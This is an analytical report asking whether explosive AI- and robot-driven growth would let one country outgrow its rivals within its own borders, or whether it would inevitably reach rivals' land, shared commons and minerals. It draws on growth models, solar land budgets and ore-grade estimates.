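# Whether explosive growth on Earth would inevitably collide with rivals' territory and resources

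## What outgrowing a rival means, and why it might lead to conflict

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, outgrowing means gaining dominance over other countries by reaching an overwhelming share of world output, without attacking or coercing them. The idea depends on a forecast that AI and robots will one day do all the work in an economy, including building more robots, and that physical output will then grow far faster than it ever has. A country that reached this point well ahead of the others could end up producing most of the world's output. Its rivals would keep their land, governments and weapons, but their economies would be small by comparison.

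Growth could lead to conflict because the Earth is finite and other people already hold much of it. Factories take up land, consume metal and energy, and give off heat and fumes. If growth continues for long enough, it will presumably affect something that a rival owns, uses or shares with everybody else. In this report, "contact" means the point at which that happens. Whether contact is inevitable, and whether it must end in a fight, depends on how the growth would work and on what nuclear weapons prevent.

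### The industrial explosion

This growth is called the industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes how it would unfold. AI would automate mental work first. Once an AI system can do the mental work that people do, at a competitive price (the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence, or AGI), its owner can run millions of copies straight away. Manual work would take longer to automate, so at first the AI would direct human workers, watching through phone cameras and telling each one how to do the job better. Forethought guesses that this, together with better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs, could raise physical output about tenfold. That gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently human bodies can work.

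Robots would then take over manual jobs one after another. Once they do all of them, from mining to assembly, factories can build more factories without people. No single robot would have to copy itself, as long as the machines together can make all their own parts. Forethought adds a later, much more speculative stage in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the supply of workers limits growth today. A country that built twice as many factories would have nobody to staff the extra ones, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make robot workers as well as goods, their owners could reinvest most of the output in more factories. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it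 earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work. Binder estimates that such an economy would double its output roughly every year. At that rate, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's total production, which includes weapons.

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow about 2.5% a year. Even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of no more than 3.5%, which implies a doubling time of 20 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026), economists who call themselves extremely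 bullish on AI, still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They grant that textbook models allow explosive growth, but doubt that all the necessary assumptions will hold, such as fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on whatever the machines produce. As of July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve indicators, showed no decisive evidence of such a transformation.

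Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Binder tracks physical output and declines to convert it into GDP, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse, while the economists forecast GDP. A country could in principle multiply its steel production while its GDP rose modestly, and physical output is what matters for a collision with its neighbours. But if physical output also grows at something like the economists' pace, no country outgrows its rivals this way, and a collision stays hypothetical for decades.

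### What nuclear weapons rule out

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. States therefore hide their weapons in submarines, harden the silos that hold them, or keep them moving on trucks. An attacker would have to destroy practically all of these weapons at once, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

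Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run the greater risk of escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, but Washington has little leverage over Moscow on matters Moscow regards as vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government. Nuclear states can still use sanctions, pressure and even war against each other, but there is a limit to what one can force another to accept.

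A bigger arsenal does not obviously raise that limit. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) argues against theorists who think nuclear superiority would let the United States compel other nuclear powers. AI might raise the limit. Nikita Lalwani, who took part in the same interview and used to work on technology and national security at the White House, named three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy every weapon in one blow, cut the communications through which leaders order a launch, or build missile defences that can stop whatever survives. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could put a country in a position to defeat a second strike. The attempt would have to work almost perfectly, because any weapons that got through could destroy the attacker's cities.

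Outgrowing a rival seems to offer a way around this. A leader that only builds factories at home has attacked nobody, and a rival that launched missiles in response would risk its own destruction. Deterrence protects a state from attack, but it doesn't stop that state's share of the world economy from shrinking. Even so, a country with 99% of world output could not safely order a nuclear-armed one to hand over a province. The larger country would gain control of nearly everything else, which is why it matters so much who owns the rest.

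### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson made the case for this route, which he called speculative, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary growth, he points out, countries keep their relative sizes. If American output is eight times Britain's and both economies grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century. A lead widens only if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger.

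Robots that build robots are not quite enough for that. If technology didn't change, their number would double at a steady rate, and a country with a head start would stay ahead of a later starter by the same ratio. Growth accelerates because factories get better at making robots as they make more of them. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled.

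Davidson illustrates the effect with a formula, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. If one country starts at 1.5 and another at 1, the smaller has reached only 2.5 when the larger reaches 15, and is still just under 3 when the larger reaches 150. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can't be taken literally near that date, but a large lead doesn't require such extreme growth. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, a ratio of 128 to 1.

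Countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States has a quarter of world output and the other three-quarters trade among themselves, the United States falls behind. So Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners, to outgrow the rest. He thinks this is plausible. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

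A leader would also struggle to do without foreign suppliers, since making advanced chips takes machines and skills from many countries. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third but still leave the leader with the larger share, and that the leader could avoid most of the damage by withdrawing from trade gradually. Another worry is that a winning coalition could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and the partners may foresee this. Davidson thinks a single government, or a bloc that shares an ideology, could accept that risk.

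The objection Davidson finds hardest is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is quicker than discovering it, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for long stretches of the 20th century. Companies in the leading country would have a strong incentive to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and a lot of the robot-building would then happen there. To outgrow the world, a government would have to forbid some of its firms' most profitable sales. Davidson doubts that the United States in its current form would do this. He thinks an alliance is more likely to do it, by extending today's export controls on AI chips, and that a small group that had seized power might also do it.

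*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulated a contest between two economies under thousands of different assumptions and found a similar split. In some runs copying and slow investment closed the gap, while in others feedback turned a modest lead into extreme dominance.

Davidson's argument is about economics, and he says twice that he is setting aside whether other countries would intervene militarily to stop the leader from pulling ahead. This is a large omission, because the appeal of this route to dominance is that it involves no aggression.

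### The collision claim

The counter-claim is that growth on this scale cannot stay peaceful because it must eventually reach things that rivals own or share, causing the confrontation that outgrowing a rival is meant to avoid. Confrontation here means the threat or use of economic or military force over such contact. An embargo counts, but a diplomatic protest or a rise in the price of copper does not.

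Davidson expects a leader that has reached the limits of technology to stop growing. Others would then catch up, unless the leader had used its lead to take control of resources that nobody has claimed. Most of those are in space, but his list includes the high seas. A leader that kept strictly within its borders might avoid contact with rivals and then lose its lead.

The claim that explosive growth would inevitably lead to a collision with rivals depends on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The first is that the leader's growth will reach rivals' territory or resources, but this might not happen until the leader has already outgrown everyone. The second is that trade or engineering can't resolve the dispute, but the owner of a disputed mine might sell it, or engineers might find a substitute for the ore. The third is that the dispute will turn into confrontation, but a rival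 might bitterly resent the leader and still not fight, because deterrence protects the leader as well.

People who make the claim also tend to switch between "inevitable" and "likely by default". Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three assertions has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 51%, which is worrying but far from inevitable. However, a growing economy would have many points of contact with its rivals, which could raise the risk. If there were ten unrelated contacts and each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in threats, the chance that at least one did would be 65%. A single workable path that avoids confrontation is enough to refute inevitability. Refuting "likely by default", which is a claim about what happens when no one makes a special effort, would require showing that governments would actually take that path.

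A rival might also act before any contact, out of fear of the growth itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lays out the reasoning that a small lead in AI could quickly widen into a decisive economic and industrial one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower's countermeasures also work much better while the gap is small, which gives it a reason to act early. Such a conflict could break out even if the leader needed no territory or resources from abroad. So outgrowing rivals could be dangerous even if the growth fits inside one country, and evidence that rivals would attack a fast-growing leader would not show that resources were the cause.

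### Who holds what the leader needs

The leader can use the land, ore and sunlight within its own borders without anyone else's consent, so its use of them is limited only by how much there is.

Some of the resources a fast-growing country needs belong to other owners who may be willing to sell, such as copper in a foreign mine or machines that only a foreign company can make. Buying them can be friendly, since it is ordinary trade and the seller gets richer. The trouble starts when an owner refuses to sell, or when a rival pressures the owner to refuse. Refusal is more likely than usual when a country is trying to outgrow others, because on Davidson's account it has to withhold its best technology from them. Some of those countries may well respond by withholding their minerals.

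Many states use the high seas, the low orbits where satellites fly, and the atmosphere, with its limited capacity to absorb heat and emissions, but no state owns them. A leading state cannot buy them because there is no owner to pay, and an agreement would have to include a great many users. Other states ship goods and fish on the high seas, and some hide the submarines they depend on for a second strike there, so Davidson's description of these waters as "unclaimed" makes them sound emptier than they are.

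The sorting applies to resources, not whole industries. A steelworks can stand on domestic land, run on imported ore and send its smoke and heat into air that every country shares. A country could therefore have plenty of room left for steelworks and still affect its rivals through the air.

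## How much growth it takes, and how much fits inside one country

A leader could avoid contact with its rivals if it outgrew them before it ran out of room at home. Whether that is possible depends on how much growth dominance requires and how much growth the leader's own land could power. It also depends on speed, because slow growth would give rivals time to copy the leader's technology. Damon Binder's 2026 estimates of speed are the most detailed.

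### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Binder starts from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The newest full set covers 2017. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables give the buildings and machines each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points.

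The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it consumed nothing and put all its output into expansion. Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year. Producing x uses up Ax in ingredients, wears out Dx of equipment, and requires a stock of buildings and machines Kx. Whatever is left after ingredients and repairs can add to that stock. If every industry grows at the same rate λ, the additions must equal λKx, so:

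x − Ax − Dx = λKx

Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with positive output in all of them, and its λ is the highest growth rate the economy can sustain. Suppose, for example, that a single industry needs $1.50 of machinery to produce $1 of goods a year, and spends 20 cents of that dollar on materials and 10 cents on repairs. That leaves 70 cents for new machinery, so the industry can grow at 0.7 / 1.5, or 47% a year compounded continuously, and double in about 18 months.

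Wages don't appear in the equation because robots and computers do all the work. Binder adds the cost of those machines as extra inputs: the $30,000 robots, and servers that each cost about $425,000, including their share of a data centre, and replace more than a hundred workers. These costs matter little. Even if both were ten times higher, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories running their present hours.

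Running plants for longer hours makes more difference. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, and at that level of production Binder's economy grows at 0.59 a year, doubling in 14 months. If every plant ran day and night all week, it would grow at 0.95 a year and double in nine months. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the two. Both growth rates allow for mines that need twice as much equipment as now, a one-month wait for new machinery and a six-month wait for new buildings.

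They also assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production needs. Binder uses a standard economic model of saving to estimate how much people would rather consume than reinvest. Including that consumption gives a doubling time of 1.2 to 2.2 years. In the Forethought essay, Davidson's guess for physical capital is also about one year.

The estimates are probably too low because they leave out all new technology except the automation itself. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder redesigns production for a world of nearly free labour, using only methods that exist or once existed. The changes include building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, raising average plants to the standard of the best, and scrapping equipment that serves only human workers. With that equipment gone, the economy could double in about seven months. The same economy running entirely on present-day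 solar plants would need about 17 months, because they take a lot of capital to build. The slower figure matters because a leader that wanted to grow for long without burning fossil fuels would depend heavily on solar power.

Binder has also sketched a solar power system for a fast-growing economy. Its panels are thin plastic film that is unrolled on the ground and lasts one year, and its batteries are mostly iron ore. Counting storage, power lines and the factories that make it all, the system could double in ten days to a month. But this is an upper limit on how fast energy supply could grow, and robots or computer chips might well limit the economy to slower growth.

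Some of Binder's readers think chip factories would be the real bottleneck because they are so complex and slow to build. Binder doubts this, since chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but concedes that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the broad sectors in the tables. This seems the most serious weakness of the method, because the tables can show that the economy has enough "electronics" even when a single indispensable machine is missing.

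It is also unclear whether anybody would reinvest at these rates. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, and the risk of a collision with rivals depends as much on the likelihood of such growth as on its upper limit.

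### The slow start

No country could begin at these speeds. Today's rich economies produce plenty of consumer goods and services but relatively little of the machinery and metal that make up a self-copying economy. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the changeover sector by sector, assuming people keep consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metal output doubles within months because it starts so small, while electricity and other utilities grow the slowest. With factories running their current hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Emergency hours would cut the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays push it back to about four.

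The changeover doesn't require investing an enormous share of output. In a simpler version of the model, investors who put 13% of US output into a fully automated sector double total output in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve. The time depends on the logarithm of the initial investment, so even a tiny investment catches up fairly soon.

Binder regards energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs it. Binder's model keeps foreign trade at its present level, and all additional production comes from domestic factories and stays at home. A country would need this kind of growth to outgrow its rivals without coming into contact with them. However, Binder assumes this growth and puts no limit on the country's land or ore.

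### How many times over the leader must grow

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world produces three times as much. If the rest stood still, the United States would have to triple its output to reach half of the world total. To reach 90% it would need nine times the output of everyone else, which means growing 27-fold. To reach 99% it would need 99 times their output, or 297-fold growth. For any starting share s and target share p, the required multiple is

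m = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − s) / s]

The three targets take 1.6, 4.8 and 8.2 doublings. If growth is measured by energy output and Binder's transition model is right, 27-fold growth would take between seven and ten years, not counting construction delays.

Rivals are unlikely to stop growing for ten years. Suppose the leader doubles every year and its rivals double every two years. In two years the leader quadruples while the rivals double, so it gains only a factor of two on them. To reach a given share of world output, the leader therefore needs the square of the growth it would need if its rivals didn't grow. That means growing 9-fold to reach half of world output, 729-fold to reach 90%, and about 88,000-fold to reach 99%.

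More generally, if the leader doubles every a years and its rivals every b years, the leader must grow by m raised to the power b / (b − a). The result is extremely sensitive to how fast the rivals grow. To reach 90% of world output, the leader needs 81-fold growth if they double every four years, but nearly 20,000-fold growth if they double every 18 months. So the copying of technology, which Davidson found the hardest objection to outgrowing, affects both whether the leader wins and how much land, metal and energy it uses on the way, and therefore how likely it is to need other countries' resources.

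A leader with a head start needs less growth. If its output doubles every year and its rivals begin growing at the same rate five years later, it will have grown 32-fold and hold over 90% of world output by the time they start. After that, both sides grow at the same rate, so their shares stay constant, at least until one side runs out of room.

Dominance might also come well before 90%. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is how long economies have recently taken to double. A leader with a quarter of world output would have to grow six-fold to produce twice as much as everyone else combined, but would only have to double to produce twice as much as a single rival of its own size.

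The First Gulf War offers some historical support for this. The American-led coalition had a few decades' lead in military technology, and in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, puts the casualty ratio at hundreds or even 1,000 to 1 in the coalition's favour.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a few decades' lead over a country that does have them doesn't obviously bring dominance. A larger economy also gains a technological lead only if it spends some of its extra output on research. In Binder's main calculation the technology never changes, so the leader would have many more of the same factories. The six-fold threshold therefore applies to a leader whose technology improves as its economy grows, and whose rivals can't copy what it learns.

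### How much fits on the leader's own land

The number of doublings a country has left before it reaches some physical limit is

doublings available = log₂(limit / present use)

Each doubling uses as much room as all the earlier ones combined, so a limit that looks distant may be only a few doublings away.

Land is the first limit to consider, and energy is a useful way to measure it, because a solar-powered economy would need far more land for panels than for factories. Suppose a solar plant delivers 20 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, which requires a sunny site and closely packed rows. Many existing plants deliver less. The United States has about 9.1 million square kilometres of land. A tenth of it, an area about a third larger than Texas, would supply 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), roughly what the whole world uses today. All of it would supply about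 180 TW. The country now uses about 3 TW, counting the fuel that power plants and engines burn.

So it could increase its energy use 6-fold (2.6 doublings) on a tenth of its land, or 60-fold (5.9 doublings) on all of it. If energy use grows in proportion to output, the targets compare with these limits as follows.

| Share of world output | Growth if rivals stand still | Solar land needed | Growth if rivals double every two years | Solar land needed |
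|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 5% of US land | 9-fold | 15% of US land |
| 90% | 27-fold | 45% of US land | 729-fold | 12 times all US land |
| 99% | 297-fold | 5 times all US land | about 88,000-fold | about 1,500 times all US land |

Half of world output fits easily inside the country in either case. A 90% share is physically possible if rivals stand still, but it would require covering nearly half the country with solar panels, and those in Alaska and the cloudier states would yield less than 20 watts per square meter. If rivals grow even half as fast as the leader, 90% is far out of reach. The 99% share in the last column would take more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

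China has slightly more land than the United States, about 9.4 million square kilometres, and uses more energy, about 5.5 TW. A tenth of its land would give 19 TW and all of it 188 TW, enough for 1.8 and 5.1 doublings of its energy use. How much China would have to grow to reach 90% of world output, if its rivals did not grow, depends on how its current share is measured. At market prices its share is about 17%, so it would have to grow 44-fold, which is more than its land could power. But it uses about 30% of the world's energy, and if that is the better guide to physical production, 21-fold growth is enough and takes about 60% of its land. By the same measure the United States starts with only 16% and would need nearly 80% of its land. Weapons and robots are physical goods, so the energy measure seems closer to what a rival would fear.

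A commenter on Forethought's essay argued that even a small nation could easily outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start in AI and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Shulman suggests the United Arab Emirates as a small country that would allow very fast construction, which is plausible. But solar panels across all of its territory would deliver about 1.7 TW, less than a tenth of the power the world uses now. A small country could grow enormously for its size and still have to expand abroad long before it produced most of the world's goods.

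An alliance has more land than a single country and needs less growth to reach the same share of world output. The United States, Canada, Australia, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea together produce slightly more than half of world output, use roughly 6.5 TW and have about 31 million square kilometres of land. Starting from half, they would need to grow 9-fold to reach 90% if other economies did not grow, and solar panels on a tenth of their land would supply enough energy. If rivals grew at half the alliance's rate, reaching 90% would require 81-fold growth and panels on about 85% of its land. This is probably the most favourable case for outgrowing rivals without coming into contact with them, and it depends on allies accepting this use of their countryside.

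Public opposition could stop the building long before the land ran out. Rich countries already restrict new homes and power plants. Shulman thinks such limits would give way. He expects some governments to permit construction if it can make their citizens a hundred times richer, and others to follow once they see the results. His argument is persuasive about the world as a whole but less reassuring for a leader. If Americans refused to cover Nevada with panels and the Emirates allowed it, the growth would happen in the Emirates, and American companies might do the building there.

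### What could stretch the limit

Better technology would raise the limit or lower the energy needed per unit of output, and each factor of two would allow one more doubling. Some of these gains are fairly easy. Binder's plastic-film panels cover the ground completely and turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, which after losses gives about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place. Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), reported a laboratory cell that converts 39% of ordinary sunlight. Such cells in the same arrangement would give a little over 60 watts, about three times the figure in the table.

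Electricity also does more work than fuel per unit of energy, because engines and power stations lose most of their fuel's energy as heat. Binder counts one unit of electricity as replacing three units of fossil fuel. If electrification halved the energy behind each unit of American output and better panels doubled the yield of each square metre, the same land would support four times as much output. The 27-fold growth that takes 45% of the country's land in the table would then fit on 11%. The 297-fold growth would still need slightly more land than the country has, and the 729-fold growth would need three times the country's land.

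Heavy industry has little room for further efficiency gains. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the chemistry allows, and Binder notes that decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. An economy growing as fast as possible would also make more metal and machinery than today's, so its energy use per dollar of output could rise for a while.

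But the part of the economy that matters for power politics starts small. A country could increase its production of machine tools, drones and missiles 27-fold while its total energy use grew far less, by shifting factories and power away from other uses. It would then overtake its rivals in weapons well before it overtook them in total output.

Nuclear power would largely remove the land problem. A large reactor produces about 250 watts per square metre of its site, more than ten times the solar figure. A 27-fold American expansion would need 81 TW, which reactors could supply from about 3.6% of the country's land. That would take around 90,000 large reactors, compared with about 440 in the world today.

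Binder prefers solar for fast growth because large reactors take so long to build. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, similarly notes that the world struggles to complete a dozen reactors a year. Shulman blames this mostly on safety rules that made reactors uncompetitive, and he thinks military rivalry would remove such obstacles. Robots might shorten building times, and fuel and the heat reactors add to the planet would then limit nuclear power.

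Computing could stretch the limit furthest. Shulman points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, while a server with eight of today's AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts. Binder's estimates imply that the server does the work of about 30 brains, which is 400 watts per brain. Shulman treats one chip as roughly one brain, which is 1,500 watts per brain. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow 20 to 75 times as much AI work from the same power, or four to six doublings, though estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by factors of thousands.

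Half of the power from a tenth of US land would run 450 billion brain-equivalents at 20 watts each, more than 50 for every person alive. Shulman values the work of one brain-equivalent at $100 an hour, or close to a million dollars a year if it works around the clock.

An economy could grow without using much more metal or land by adding research, design, software, medical advice and entertainment. Its GDP might multiply many times while its steel production barely changed. This is the best way to fit more growth inside a country's borders, but it's unclear whether it would bring dominance. Prices would fall as the supply of such work grew, so the second hundred billion brain-equivalents might be worth less than the first.

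A rival with less computing but more factories might also outproduce the leader in weapons, which is why Binder is mostly concerned with industrial capacity. Extra thinking gives a state power over others mainly when it leads to better machines, which someone then has to build.

### One country's share of the planet's sunlight

There appears to be much more room for growth across the whole Earth. Shulman estimates that people use about 10¹³ watts and that about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5 to 10% of that sunlight would supply at least a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 brain-equivalents or 10,000 human-sized robots each. He reaches a similar total on his blog, where he estimates that solar panels covering most of the planet, including the oceans, could provide more than a thousand times today's energy use if they turned about 30% of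 the light into electricity and fuel.

He calls this level of production absurdly large. He thinks it would make sense only after a vast economic expansion, because storing the power, reaching remote places and building on the open sea would all cost extra. But it suggests that the world has room for about ten more doublings.

In an online discussion about control of space, Davidson guessed from this kind of figure that there are "so many orders of magnitude for growth on Earth" that a country could win a decisive advantage without leaving the planet. He added that he might be wrong.

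This holds up fairly well for the planet as a whole. The 891 TW that a 297-fold American expansion would take is less than a tenth of Shulman's budget. But American land could supply only 1 to 2% of that budget with today's kind of solar plant. Panels on all of it would provide about half a million watts per person, and panels on a more realistic tenth would provide about 50,000, compared with the 9,000 each American uses now. China has four times as many people, so panels on all of its land would provide only about 130,000 watts per person.

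The remaining room for growth lies in other countries' territory or in areas that no country owns. Shulman says that most of the Earth's natural resources are in international waters, and he includes floating panels among the ways to reach his total. A leading country that grew by the orders of magnitude Davidson describes would have to expand into international waters, or buy or take land from other countries.

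He and Shulman are describing the capacity of the whole planet, which doesn't mean one country could use it without coming into contact with rivals. Shulman also points to dense places like Singapore, which is very rich and has about 8,000 people per square kilometre. But Singapore imports nearly all its energy and materials, so it shows how far a country can grow by trading for what land elsewhere produces.

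Davidson expects rivals to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. How far the leader's share of the world economy would then fall also depends on how much land it has. The United States has about 6% of the world's land, so if it filled that land and expanded no further, its share of a solar-powered world economy would eventually drop towards 6%. The alliance described above would keep a larger share, but it holds only about a fifth of the world's land.

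## Minerals at home, by trade and by force

A country could get enough power for several doublings from solar panels on its own land. But the country would also need metal for the panels, cables and machines, and ore is spread far less evenly than sunlight. In an appendix to the growth estimates, Binder calculates how much harder mining would become if the whole world's economy grew, and concludes that poorer ore would barely slow growth. This assumes miners can reach every deposit in the world.

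### What growth does to ore

Unlike fuel, metal is not used up. Binder estimates that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, cables and equipment. An economy that doubled its buildings and machines without changing what they contain would need another 800 million tonnes, and the next doubling would need 1.6 billion. Recycling can maintain this stock, but it cannot supply the extra copper needed to double it.

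Mines would also have to work much faster. They now produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, or 3% of the stock, which suits a world economy growing by about 3% a year. Doubling the stock in one year would take 35 times that output. In *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026), the US Geological Survey (USGS) puts the world's copper reserves, meaning ore that companies could mine profitably today, at 980 million tonnes. That is 43 years of supply at today's rate, but only slightly more than the copper needed to double the stock once. Years of supply at the present rate, the usual measure of scarcity, is therefore misleading when growth is fast.

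Miners take the richest ore first, so the quality of what remains declines. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. A mine crushes and grinds rock, separates the metal-bearing grains into a concentrate, and sends it to a smelter. The concentrate is much the same whatever ore it came from, so smelting costs don't change. But at half the grade, a mine has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, and often has to grind it finer. One study of 34 metals, which Binder cites, found that halving the grade raises the energy needed for the whole process by about 50%.

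The cost of extracting some metals also jumps when ore falls below a certain grade. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and gold occur in two forms. Some sits in distinct mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. Most is scattered atom by atom through ordinary rock, and extracting it would require breaking down the whole rock chemically, using 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, the jump probably comes at a grade of around 0.1%. Iron and aluminium are so common that they have no such threshold, and their costs would rise gradually.

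### Binder's estimates, metal by metal

Iron matters most, because a fast-growing economy would consist largely of steel and machinery. Ores contain between 30% and 65% iron, so even the poorest is about half as rich as the best. Binder estimates that mining iron for an economy ten times today's size would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne, and concludes that geology would not limit iron at any plausible scale. That seems right for the first few doublings. Roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel are in use today, so a tenfold economy would need about 270 billion tonnes more iron. The 800 billion tonnes of known ore would yield about 240 billion if it were 30% iron. Once that ore ran out, miners would have to turn to poorer rock.

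Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. When bauxite, the usual ore, runs short, clay and other common rocks could replace it. The main constraint on making aluminium is electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne.

Copper is harder to supply because ore grades fall as the economy grows. Binder estimates that an economy twice today's size would be mining ore with about 0.37% copper, compared with 0.5% now. Equipment per tonne of copper rises in inverse proportion to the grade, so mines would need roughly 1.4 times as much. At five times today's economy, the grade would be 0.25% and mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne. At ten times, the grade would be 0.15% and they would need 3.3 times as much.

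The tenfold figure is too optimistic. Increasing the world's copper stock tenfold would require mining another 7.2 billion tonnes. The USGS estimates that in 2015 known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered ones another 3.5 billion, and mines have since taken out about 200 million. The remaining 4.8 billion would allow the stock to grow about sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. Binder does warn that the calculation probably breaks down at this point, because ordinary mills struggle with ore below 0.2% copper.

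Nickel mines would need about 1.5 times as much equipment per tonne as today if the economy doubled, and 2.5 times as much if it grew fivefold. If it grew tenfold, Binder thinks nodules from the deep seabed might keep the multiple below four. Cobalt is almost entirely a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply cannot grow independently of theirs, but many batteries no longer use it. Lithium is plentiful enough that its costs would hardly rise before the economy had grown fivefold.

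Rare earths, a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry, are fairly common overall, but they occur together in fixed proportions, and the ones that make strong magnets are a small part of the mix. Dysprosium, which lets magnets stay strong when hot, is the scarcest relative to need. To get enough of it for five or ten times as many magnets, miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times its weight in other material and store or discard most of it. Magnets without rare earths exist, but the common ferrite type stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use it have to be bigger and heavier.

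Mines produce less than 500 tonnes of platinum-group metals a year, mostly from three deposits in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. One of these metals, iridium, is used in one type of equipment that makes hydrogen from water. A year's world output of iridium, seven or eight tonnes, would be enough for about 19 gigawatts of this equipment, though another type needs no platinum metals. A reader of Binder's work calculated that getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

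All this slows growth very little, because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain behind new buildings and equipment. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two to three times as much equipment, Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, adding about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months.

Oil is a much tighter limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could probably recover another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels, a third of the oil used so far, went into building today's capital stock, for example by fuelling steelworks and construction machinery. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what the economy burned in the meantime. At that rate the oil would run out before the economy was much more than three times its present size, and the last of it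 would be very expensive.

Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last much longer, though burning that much would severely damage the climate. Companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, so a shortage of oil wouldn't stop growth, but it would push a leader towards electricity. Binder calculates that replacing fossil fuels throughout the economy would raise electricity demand by 42%.

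### American copper through five doublings

A single country's own reserves allow much less growth. The United States uses about two million tonnes of copper a year, and copper stays in use for about 40 years, so the country probably has about 80 million tonnes in its buildings, grid and machines. The USGS estimates US reserves at 47 million tonnes, enough for that stock to grow about 1.6-fold, or two-thirds of a doubling.

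Reserves exclude copper in deposits that are undiscovered or not yet profitable to mine. Worldwide, the total copper left in the ground is about five times the reserves. If the same ratio holds in the United States, the country has about 240 million tonnes, enough for two doublings. Twice that much would be enough for 2.8.

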